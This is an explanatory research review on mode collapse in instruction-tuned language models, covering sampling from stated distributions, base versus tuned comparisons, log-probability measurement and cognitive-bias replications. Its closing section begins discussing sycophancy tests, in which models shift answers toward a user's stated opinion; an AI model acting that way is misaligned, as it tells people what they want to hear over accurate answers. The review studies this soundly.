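In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked the tuned model GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at T = 1. It answered 42 in 78% of them and used only 15 of the 100 numbers. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it never gave that number, but it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Results varied across other tuned models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in 11%.

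The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When told to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1, which met the exclusions but not the proportions. Swapping the first target to 30% A and 70% B changed every answer to B. Collapse can therefore inflate a sampled effect as well as hide one, since counting answers here gives an effect of 100 percentage points when the instructions called for a change of only 40.

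Jang and colleagues then compared base and tuned versions of three open-weight models on five targets: an even draw from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five answers. From base to tuned, the average TV distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. According to its public description, Mistral's tuning used SFT without RLHF, so the increase doesn't require reinforcement learning.

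The base models were not reliable samplers either. All three missed both uneven five-answer targets by a TV distance of at least 0.30, and on the 70/30 split the tuned Llama model was closer to the target than its base (0.02 versus 0.15). TV distance also doesn't show the direction of a miss. For example, one of the uneven targets put 40% on each of the answers 1 and 5, 10% on each of 2 and 4, and nothing on 3. A model that spread its answers evenly would be 0.4 away, and one that always answered 1 would be 0.6 away.

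OLMo-2 has a public checkpoint for each stage of tuning. Its average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL with automatically checked answers. SFT and DPO therefore contributed about equally, unlike in the Olmo 3 reasoning model, where SFT dominated. Further training does not always increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the Qwen base model and was pretrained on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an average distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

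Only the base models saw worked examples in these comparisons, so the prompt format could have caused some of the gap between base and tuned models. To test this, Jang and colleagues calculated how tuning had changed the weights, added different amounts of that change to the base model, and gave every resulting model the same three-example prompt. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change added to 0.459 with all of it, and reached 0.519 at 125%. The tuned model had scored 0.540 with its chat template, so about three-quarters of the gap remained when the prompt was the same. For OLMo-2 after SFT, the format had almost no effect.

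In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama-3.1 base models of two sizes with four tuned versions of each. They asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, although 7 was their most common answer too. Among the tuned models, the version tuned only with SFT was the least biased, and Meta's own Llama-Instruct, which answered 7 most of the time, was the most biased.

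The bias can matter when an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their next-token probabilities and countered the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70B base model lost 15 more games per hundred than it won, and Llama-Instruct lost 50 more than it won.

### What the probabilities add

OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o's log-probability for A was 14.75 nats above that for B. A 70/30 split corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so producing it would take a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17. The interface allows at most 2, at which B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures up to 10 with open-weight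 models. The draws still failed tests of uniformity, and the models often did not answer in the requested format.

Reading the probabilities does not undo collapse, but it reveals changes in probability that are too small to show up in samples. Without any instruction about proportions, GPT-4o favoured A by 6.50 nats. Adding the instruction moved the log-odds 8.25 nats further towards A, away from the target of 0.85, yet all 200 samples were A with and without it. A log-odds effect shows that the output depends on the instruction, but not that the model is following it.

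For random numbers, one can compute the entire distribution, as Ansari (2026) did in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* for 15 pairs of open-weight base and tuned models. For each number, Ansari added up the probabilities of its spellings with and without a leading space, each multiplied by the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping probability, the total for "1" would include cases in which the model goes on to write "17". In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from uniform than its base. The table shows results for five of the pairs when asked for a random number from 1 to 30.

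| | TV distance, base | TV distance, tuned | Top number, base | Top number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 (6.0%) | 17 (99.96%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 (17.8%) | 15 (99.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 (19.9%) | 17 (95.7%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 (4.5%) | 17 (19.0%) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 (5.7%) | 17 (7.0%) |

These figures are for T = 1 with no restriction on which tokens the decoder may pick. Dropping the least likely tokens, a common restriction, added a median of only 0.035 to the distance, so the concentration is in the model's own probabilities.

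In 12 of the 15 pairs, the tuned model had a different favourite number from the base model, which is hard to explain with the simplest theories of tuning. If tuning rewarded only quality, the base model's proportions would be unchanged at the optimum of the KL formula, because all 30 numbers are equally good answers. If tuning sharpened the distribution, for instance through raters' preference for typical text, it would concentrate the probability on the base model's favourite. The Gemma base model gave 5 about twice the probability it gave 17, and multiplying the log-odds by a factor above one could only have increased that lead.

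The prompts may explain part of the reordering, since the base models got two worked examples and the tuned models got a chat template with "Answer:" already filled in. This difference seems unlikely to explain a case like Qwen3-1.7B, where the probability of 17 fell from 17.8% to 0.04%.

Some of the biases look like sharpening. Base models gave 1 and 30 about a third as much probability as the average number in between, and tuned models gave them almost none. Other biases look new, such as the one against 10 and 20. Base models gave these two numbers slightly more than an even share of the probability, while tuned models gave them 6% of an even share. Medians over two numbers are not strong evidence, but with a range of 1 to 100, the tuned models also avoided multiples of ten almost completely, while the base models hardly avoided them.

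### The dispute over mode collapse

Researchers had already argued over random numbers in 2022 and 2023. The pseudonymous researcher janus, whom Zhang and colleagues cite on mode collapse, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with the tuned text-davinci-002. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept producing nearly the same paragraph about there being no single answer. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and raising it to 1.9 produced gibberish. Someone who repeated the bugs test with only the question as the prompt found a weaker effect than janus's examples had suggested, with about 36% of the probability on the opening of that paragraph and 38% on "Yes".

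Janus at first attributed the collapse to RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later showed that text-davinci-002 was trained by SFT on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, and that OpenAI did not use RL until the next version, text-davinci-003. In early 2023, a reply reported that text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97, and that four prompts showed no consistent difference in entropy between the base, SFT and RL models.

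The reply also had problems. It first used davinci as the base model and found a prompt on which davinci had by far the lowest entropy. Readers then pointed out that both tuned models came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, and with that base no prompt gave such a clear result. The interface also returned probabilities for only some of the tokens, so the entropies were uncertain. Two of the four prompts imitated a computer terminal running a random-number program, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even probabilities in that setting.

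Ansari's 15 matched pairs support janus's main point, at least for direct requests for a number. The RLHF explanation is less well supported, since SFT increased the distance from the target in both Mistral and OLMo-2. The terminal prompts show that collapse depends on context, so a model that collapses on one prompt may not collapse on others.

Another objection was that next-token entropy might not show when a model's outputs have collapsed onto one outcome. An early OpenAI model tuned too strongly for positive sentiment reportedly ended every story with a wedding party. Its individual words could still have varied about as much as usual before the ending, and the entropy of single tokens would then not have shown the collapse.

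### When very small probabilities are informative

One test from the dispute asked the models for the result of a die roll. Text-davinci-002 gave the token "6" more than 73% of the probability. Text-davinci-003 gave almost none to any number from 1 to 6 and a lot to strings such as "X" or a row of underscores. An experimenter can force a number by adding a large constant to the logits of all six number tokens, which leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged. The person who ran the test doubted that these ratios could be trusted when the tokens were so unlikely.

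The doubt applies less to GPT-4o's choice between A and B, where the model almost always wrote A and the log-odds measured how far B was from becoming the more likely answer. With the die, the log-odds compare two outputs the model would hardly ever write, so even exact values are weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

The option mass, here the probability of a number followed by a stop, distinguishes these situations. In Ansari's data, the Mistral-7B base model looked the most uniform, with a TV distance from uniform of 0.061, but its option mass was only 2.7%. Ansari excluded models with an option mass below 10% from the main comparisons and discarded every result with an option mass below 0.01% as numerically meaningless.

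Rounding can also hide small effects. Many models run in bfloat16, a format that stores numbers with limited precision. Gu and colleagues report probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 from the Qwen3-8B base model, and the ten digits share only five values: 13.53%, 10.54%, 8.21%, 6.39% and 4.98%. Each value is about 1.28 times the next, which is e to the power of 0.25, so the software had apparently rounded the logits to steps of 0.25. Bfloat16 has this spacing for numbers between 32 and 64. An effect of 0.1 nats could disappear in such data.

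The size of the error depends on the model and the software. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that switching between two 16-bit formats typically changed a logit by about 0.026 in a small model. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two standard implementations of attention, one of the network's main operations. In 32-bit precision, they agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit. In bfloat16, the largest difference across tokens averaged about 2, and the top token changed on 8% of prompts. These errors affect the logits of likely and unlikely tokens alike, so they are a reason to use 32-bit precision when measuring any small effect, but not a reason to distrust rare answers in particular.

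Training and network structure give better reasons for caution about rare answers. Pretraining adjusts a model according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the order of two tokens that almost never come next has little effect on the loss. RL scores only what the model writes, which almost never includes these tokens either. The network also computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't set them all independently. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains that this can rank a poor token above a better one.

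Sampling can't replace the probabilities here, because *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the sampled rate of such rare outputs is almost always zero. An experimenter can instead reword the prompt and use higher numerical precision to check whether a log-odds effect between rare answers persists. If replacing one word of the prompt with a synonym changes the effect's sign, the effect probably has nothing to do with the manipulation.

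### Describing a distribution in words

A third way to measure a model's answers is to ask it to state the distribution, for example "A: 70%, B: 30%". On the five targets above, GPT-4o's average TV distance was 0.52 when it drew one answer per call. The best of seven attempts to improve the prompt reduced this to 0.43. When the model stated the probabilities, or wrote a list of 20 draws in a single call, the distance was 0.03. The Llama base model could also write such lists, with distances below 0.20 on all five targets, so the ability did not come from tuning.

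One of the seven attempts shows that a model can correctly follow a rule for producing a distribution and still fail to sample from it. GPT-4o was told to write a random number between 0 and 1 and then apply a rule. For the 70/30 target, the rule was to answer A if the number was below 0.7. The model applied the rule correctly every time, but all 200 numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

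Describing a distribution is a different task from sampling from it because a description has one correct answer. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that puts all its probability on the answer "A: 70%, B: 30%" describes the target perfectly, whereas one that puts all its probability on "A" fails to sample from it. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about their own method, which asks for several answers with a probability for each. They argue that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers.

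In the tests with stated proportions, the model mostly had to repeat information from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried a distribution that the prompt did not contain. A model asked directly to name a US state answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for states with probabilities and averaged ten trials, the average was close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. This is better evidence that a tuned model can report frequencies it learned in pretraining. Jang and colleagues found a similar advantage for describing the answers to real survey questions.

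A list of draws seems closer to a description of a distribution than to a sample from it, although it looks more like sampling than a stated percentage does. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten separate lists of 20 for each target, and the items came in nearly the same order every time. When each list had only one item, the collapse returned in full. West and Potts saw something similar when they asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10 at once. Some of the large tuned models matched the uniform frequencies better than the base model did, but their most common kind of list had no repeated numbers. Ten independent uniform draws would have no repeats only about once in 650 tries, and would typically have three.

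*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on random draws from a range of statistical distributions. When the models wrote many draws in one reply, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions. When each draw came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models didn't pass on any distribution.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap for biased coins, and *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The second paper also measured the log-probabilities of single coin flips, which were badly off target, while written sequences of 30 flips and stated proportions were not. Token probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what a model can report about a distribution. An accurate description is also no evidence about the model's own choices. A model could correctly report how people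 answered each wording of the outbreak question and show no framing effect in its own samples or log-odds.

In *BehaviorBench* (2026), by contrast, most general-purpose models came closer to the distribution of human answers when they described it than when researchers sampled their answers. Centaur-70B, which is tuned on human behaviour, ranked second when sampled and last when asked for a description.

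## Repeating psychology experiments on models

Mode collapse causes a different problem in psychology experiments, which compare answers between two conditions. If every answer is the same, the usual statistical tests cannot be used because the answers do not vary.

### Experiments in which the answers barely varied

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, encountered this problem with text-davinci-003, one of the tuned models from the mode-collapse dispute. They took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on people, and ran each one on the model about 1,000 times at T = 1. They could carry out their planned analysis for only eight. Three of the eight matched the original study's result, and three matched the Many Labs 2 result.

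In the other six studies, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a question that the analysis depended on. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste, morals and politics as uniformly as if they had a correct answer. In only one study, they tried telling the model to answer as a person with a random age, religion and education, and this did not restore the variation.

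In one of the six studies, participants say whether they would travel to another branch of a store to save money on one of two items. In Many Labs 2, 49% would go when the discount was on the cheap item and 32% when it was on the expensive one, a difference of 0.72 nats in log-odds. Text-davinci-003's answer was to go in all 520 runs of each condition.

Like the counts of zero gambles after a shift in log-odds, the absence of any choices to stay is almost no evidence that the effect is absent. Suppose the log-odds of staying were −8 when the discount was on the cheap item and −7.28 when it was on the expensive one, a difference as large as in people. With 520 runs per condition, there would still be a 59% chance that no run in either condition chose to stay. If the log-odds were −8 in both conditions, the chance would be 71%. The observed result is therefore only 1.2 times as likely without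 an effect as with one of human size. It isn't evidence for an effect either, since an effect in the opposite direction could produce the same counts.

Uniform answers are more informative when they occur in only one condition. In the trolley dilemma, diverting a trolley so that it killed one person instead of five was judged permissible in 36% of runs, while pushing a man in front of it was judged permissible in none of 1,030. Because the second condition had no variation, the planned statistic could not be computed and the exact size of the effect is unknown, but the difference has the same direction as in people and is probably more than 5 nats.

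The researchers also reversed the order of the answers, which revealed an effect in another of the six studies. In this study, participants choose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. In one condition they are certain to receive the prize they choose, and in the other they have a 1% chance of receiving it. With the kiss listed first, the model chose it in every run of both conditions. With the kiss listed second, the model chose it every time when the prize was certain, but only 54% of the time when the chance was 1%. In that order, the small chance lowered the log-odds of the kiss by at least about 5 nats. The original study had found the opposite, with more people choosing the kiss when the chance was small. If the order of the options adds a constant to the log-odds, the small chance had the same effect when the kiss was listed first, but the sampled answers didn't show it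 because they were all the same.

When asked about its political views, the model almost always picked the last option. When the options ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, 99.6% of runs chose strongly conservative, and when the order was reversed, 99.3% chose strongly liberal. In the runs where it chose a liberal label, its moral ratings were still closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals, so the label was a poor guide to its other answers.

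Option log-odds could have separated the effect of position from the model's preference between the answers. Let c be the log-odds of "strongly conservative" against "strongly liberal" apart from position, and s the advantage of being listed last. The log-odds are c + s in the original order and c − s in the reversed one, so their average is c and half their difference is s. The counts show only that s exceeds the absolute value of c by nearly 6 nats, and c could have either sign. The same calculation for each condition of the shopping study would have estimated the framing effect without the position bias. The model was told to answer with a single capital letter, so the log-odds could have been read at one token position, provided that OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of both letters.

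Low variation can also inflate an effect size. Park and colleagues reported some results as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. People judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. The d for this effect was 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for text-davinci-003. A model whose answers vary little within each condition will have a very large d even if the means are no further apart than in people.

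### Three biases in base and tuned models

Park and colleagues tested no base model, so their results can't show whether tuning caused the uniformity. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, did compare base models with tuned ones. They concluded that tuning either introduces biases like those of people or amplifies them. They studied three:

- **Decoy effect.** A buyer chooses between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one. The treatment adds a third phone that is worse than one of them, the target, in both price and quality, but not worse than the other in both. People then choose the target more often, although nobody should want the third phone.
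- **Certainty effect.** In the control condition, the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment, it is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The $4,000 gamble has the higher expected value both times, but people tend to switch to the certain $3,000.
- **Belief bias.** People tend to accept an argument as logically valid if they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, although the conclusion is true. The control arguments have the same form but use made-up words.

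For each test, one answer is the target. In the belief tests it is the logically correct answer, and there are separate scores for valid and invalid arguments. If a_i is the model's answer to item i, and there are N_T treatment items and N_C control items, then

bias score = (number of treatment items with a_i = target) / N_T − (number of control items with a_i = target) / N_C

A model that chose the target in 90% of treatment items and 70% of control items would score 0.20. A positive score means the effect is in the same direction as in humans. The table lists each base model (DaVinci, T5 and Mistral-7B) followed by a tuned model from the same family.

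| | DaVinci | text-davinci-003 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral-7B | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, expensive target | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

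The tuned model has the higher score in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Text-davinci-002, an earlier tuned model, scored between DaVinci and text-davinci-003 on all five tests. However, as readers pointed out in the dispute over mode collapse, OpenAI probably did not tune DaVinci to make the other two, so the T5 and Mistral pairs are better evidence about tuning.

### Different measures for the two kinds of model

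Itzhak and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate the tuned models' answers. The base models often continued with more questions instead of answering, so the researchers compared the likelihoods of the possible answers and took the most likely one as the model's choice.

They first corrected these likelihoods with a method from Holtzman and colleagues called DC-PMI (domain conditional pointwise mutual information). It is meant to remove a model's general preference for an answer string, such as a habit of continuing "Answer:" with "Option 2" whatever the question. The corrected score of an answer a is

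ln P(a | full prompt) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

Suppose a base model's log-odds of "Option 2" against "Option 1" are +0.5 in the control condition and +0.9 in the treatment. If the log-odds after "Answer:" alone are +0.7, subtracting them gives corrected values of −0.2 and +0.2. The log-odds effect is 0.4 with or without the correction, because the same number is subtracted in both conditions. However, the correction changes the model's choice in the control condition from "Option 2" to "Option 1", while its choice in the treatment remains "Option 2". The bias measured from choices on this item therefore goes from zero to the largest possible value, in the opposite direction if "Option 1" is the target.

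The researchers checked whether using two methods mattered. In small-scale experiments, applying the correction to the tuned models gave similar results, so they reported the uncorrected ones. This is somewhat reassuring about the tuned models' scores. But tuned models often favour one answer by several nats, so subtracting a small baseline would rarely change their choice. The check is much weaker evidence about base models, whose answers are closer in log-probability, so a correction could more easily reverse their choice.

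More recent work suggests that the choice of method matters mainly for base models. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. For five tuned models and several tuning checkpoints, the most probable option letter matched the greedy written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts. The two matched less often for base models given plain text. In one model, OLMo-2, tuning raised the rate of switching to the suggested wrong answer from 33% to 43%, as measured by letter probabilities. The increase was statistically significant with that measure (p = 0.04) but not with scores from generated text (p = 0.21).

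### What one choice per item leaves out

The bias score also keeps only the top answer to each item, a problem that would have remained even if the same method had been applied to every model. Sharpening alone doesn't change this score, which is an advantage over sampled rates. But as in the framing test with Jev, the score only counts effects that change the top answer.

Suppose a base model favours whichever option comes last by 2 nats, and the treatment adds 0.6 nats in favour of the target. The log-odds of the target go from +2 to +2.6 when it is last and from −2 to −1.4 when it is first. No choice changes, so the bias score is zero. If tuning removes the position preference and leaves log-odds of −0.3 in the control condition, the same treatment raises them to +0.3, which changes every choice and gives a score of 1. A researcher would conclude that tuning had created the bias, although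 the treatment shifted the log-odds by the same amount in both models.

Itzhak and colleagues found that DaVinci chose the last option almost every time in the decoy tests, whatever the options were. They used every ordering of the options, so a model that always picks the last one chooses the target in half of the two-option control items and a third of the three-option treatment items. Its bias score would be 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, and DaVinci's two decoy scores were −0.15 and −0.17. The certainty test has two options in both conditions, so the same habit would give a score of zero, which is what DaVinci scored. We therefore can't tell from these scores, which record only DaVinci's answers, whether the manipulations affected its probabilities.

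A model that picks at random among all the options would also score −0.17 on the decoy test, so zero is not a neutral score. If tuning taught it to reject the inferior third option but it still picked at random between the other two, its score would rise to zero without any decoy effect. This could explain part of the increase from DaVinci to text-davinci-003.

A strong preference for the target in the control condition causes a different problem. If a model chooses the target in a share c of control items, its score cannot exceed 1 − c. Flan-T5 chose the expensive target in nearly 100% of control items, so the decoy could hardly increase that share. In the treatment, the model sometimes preferred the even more expensive decoy, which produced the score of −0.18. Text-davinci-003's score of 0.67 on the certainty effect was possible only because it chose the target in at most a third of control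 items. Log-odds have no such ceiling, so they could have shown whether the decoy raised Flan-T5's preference for the target over the original alternative.

A change in the control answers can also lower the bias score while the behaviour of interest gets worse. Of two Flan-T5 models, the larger accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions. It also accepted more of the controls, which were invalid arguments made of nonsense words, so its bias score for invalid arguments was lower.

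Mistral-7B provides the most direct evidence that a low score can come from the test format. In the main experiment, the base model scored 0.03 on the certainty effect and Mistral-Instruct scored 0.29. The researchers then put a few unrelated choices before the question, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, to show the base model the format. Its score rose to 0.31, so the effect can appear without tuning, although the examples also raised the tuned model's score. The other base models' scores stayed low with such examples, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain every difference in the table.

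Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with prompt format. When they gave both the base and tuned versions the chat template, tuning seemed to make four of the six models more susceptible to misleading cues. But most of the base models could barely answer the questions in that format. With plain text, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of the four. Itzhak and colleagues used the chat template for Mistral-Instruct and plain text for its base model, so their comparison mixed the effect of tuning with the effect of the prompt format.

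There is also independent evidence that belief bias does not depend on tuning. The belief items came from *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), which found the bias in every model tested, including base models. The study also included an easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Accuracy was so high that the study detected no significant effect of believability, but the models' confidence, a continuous measure, showed signs of an effect that the ceiling on accuracy had concealed.

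The 2023 study remains good evidence that users of these tuned models would have seen the biases in written answers, but it is weaker evidence that tuning created them. Base scores could be near zero because the manipulation did not affect the probabilities, or because its effect was too small to overcome a tendency to choose answers by their position. The researchers had already computed the likelihoods for the base models, so reporting the differences in log-odds would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

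### Exchanging the tuning data

Two years later, some of the same researchers reached a different view of where the biases come from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, a design they call cross-tuning. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models. Models tuned on the same data should resemble each other if biases come from the instructions, while models with the same base should resemble each other if biases come from pretraining.

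The models clustered more by base model than by instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when models are no closer to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. Only grouping by base model was significantly better than random grouping, although 0.104 is a weak separation. Six models that other teams had tuned from Llama-2 and Mistral showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.096 for base model and 0.014 for instruction data.

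Exchanging the two datasets hardly changed the average belief-bias score on valid arguments, which was −0.20 and −0.23 for the tuned OLMo models and 0.10 and 0.08 for T5. The OLMo result also contradicts the earlier generalisation that tuning raises bias scores, since the base OLMo had scored 0.04 on the same test.

The random seed sometimes had a large effect on the scores. For OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, the three seeds gave scores of −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. For T5 tuned on Flan, the scores for the certainty effect had a standard deviation of 0.13, larger than the rise from 0.09 to 0.17 between T5 and Flan-T5 in the earlier study. With only one tuned model per base, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance in training.

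The researchers also departed from the original training recipes by updating only a small set of added weights and cutting the Flan data from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models averaged 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5. More thorough tuning may therefore have a larger effect than the researchers measured.

The paper attributes its results to a latent bias that forms in pretraining and becomes visible after tuning. This would be the reverse of suppression, since the base model's probabilities would contain an effect that doesn't appear in its samples or top answers. It could plausibly explain why models with near-zero base scores diverge consistently after tuning. But the clusters contain only tuned models, and the paper gives base scores for just three biases, all between −0.03 and 0.09. Models with the same base could also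 resemble each other for other reasons, such as a shared tendency to choose certain positions on the answer scale.

Most of the 32 scores also depend on the baseline, so two models with different starting points can get very different scores for the same change. For 30 of the biases, the model picks a point on a scale, and the score is the difference between the treatment and control answers divided by the larger of the two. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.5, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.11.

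A likelihood measure could test the latent-bias account directly. The test would compute the log-odds effect for each of the 32 biases in both base models, varying the answer order, and compare these effects with those in the tuned models. If the biases are latent, the effects in base OLMo should predict those in the tuned OLMo models better than the effects in base T5 do. If the base effects are zero or unrelated to the tuned ones, pretraining must shape the biases in some other way, for instance by determining how a model responds to tuning.

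### Errors that disappeared

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) appear to have found the opposite of what Itzhak and colleagues reported in their first paper. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, they used 150 problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), in which an obvious answer comes to mind but is wrong. For example, if a bat colony doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it half fills the cave after 59 days, but many people answer 30. At temperature 0, text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive wrong answer to 80% of the problems, compared with 55% for people. ChatGPT-3.5 gave it to 15% and ChatGPT-4 to none.

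Text-davinci-003 was already a tuned model, and according to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 was a further tuned version of it, so this is not a comparison between base and tuned models. The two studies agree that text-davinci-003 was prone to human-like errors, and Hagendorff and colleagues describe what happened at a later stage of tuning. The tasks also differ, since CRT problems, unlike choices between phones, have a correct answer. GPT-4 still had a decoy score of 0.38 in Itzhak and colleagues' tests when the target was the expensive option.

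Intuitive errors also appeared in models that had not been tuned. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), the base models BLOOM and LLaMA gave intuitive answers to 56% and 63% of a similar set of problems. Much smaller models mostly gave answers that were wrong in other ways. A model has to understand a problem to some extent before the intuitive answer can mislead it, so a low rate of intuitive errors may mean either that the model is too weak to be misled or that it is good enough to avoid the error.

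The ChatGPT models worked through the problem before giving a result in most of their answers. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer without an explanation, ChatGPT-4's intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%, and its correct answers fell from 95% to 88%. Written reasoning had hidden some of the model's tendency to make intuitive errors, but most of the improvement remained without it.

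The answers to the remaining problems don't show whether the trap had any influence. An experimenter with access to the probabilities could ask for the number alone and compare the intuitive answer with other wrong numbers, such as "30" with "40" in the bat problem. Because "30" may be more common in general, the same comparison in a version of the problem without the doubling would serve as a control. If the trap raises the log-odds of "30" over "40", its influence is present but suppressed; otherwise it is absent, at least in immediate answers. This would not show what the model does when it reasons first, because the probability of the final number then depends on the reasoning it has written. Identifying the training stage responsible would also require checkpoints from before and after that stage.

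Recent models show no single pattern. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases in seven tuned models. It took ten samples per item at T = 1 and used average answers instead of a single choice. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, went in the same direction as in humans. Framing effects reliably went the opposite way, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's overall susceptibility. With five items per bias, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

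Some recent models still give uniform answers. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave models 471 personas with different levels of cognitive reflection and had each persona answer two four-item CRTs. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks on both tests, which fewer than 10% of people did. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made some intuitive errors, but 49% to 85% of their personas still got full marks. Because Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores did not vary, the researchers could not estimate how well they followed the assigned levels of reflection. The model may have ignored those levels on these questions, or a low level may have made intuitive answers more probable without the model ever giving one.

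## Agreement with the user in base and tuned models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move its answer towards the user's stated view. The best-known early test of it used probabilities from both base and tuned models, unlike most of the psychology experiments. Researchers who used this test still reached opposite conclusions about base models.

### The two-option test

Perez, Ringer and colleagues introduced the test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each item has a short first-person biography that expresses an opinion, followed by a question with two lettered answers, one of which matches the biography. The items cover politics, philosophy and research on natural language processing (NLP). Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, print an item in which Mark, an NLP researcher from Seattle, rejects the view that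 research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track. The question is whether most such research is on the wrong track, with "Agree" as option A and "Disagree" as option B, so B is the answer that matches Mark's view.

The prompt presents the biography and question as a human's turn in a dialogue. It then opens the assistant's turn with "I believe the best answer is", so that the option comes next. Perez and colleagues measured the share of items on which the answer that agreed with the user had a higher probability than the other answer. A share of 50% is neutral.

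Their large models agreed with the user very often, and at a similar rate regardless of the number of RLHF steps, including zero. The researchers found this worrying but perhaps unsurprising, since internet pretraining text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

### A rerun on OpenAI's models

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist was surprised by the result that base models strongly predict the assistant will agree with the user. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the assistant shares the user's opinions, so such a strong prediction looked miscalibrated. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) discusses nostalgebraist's results.

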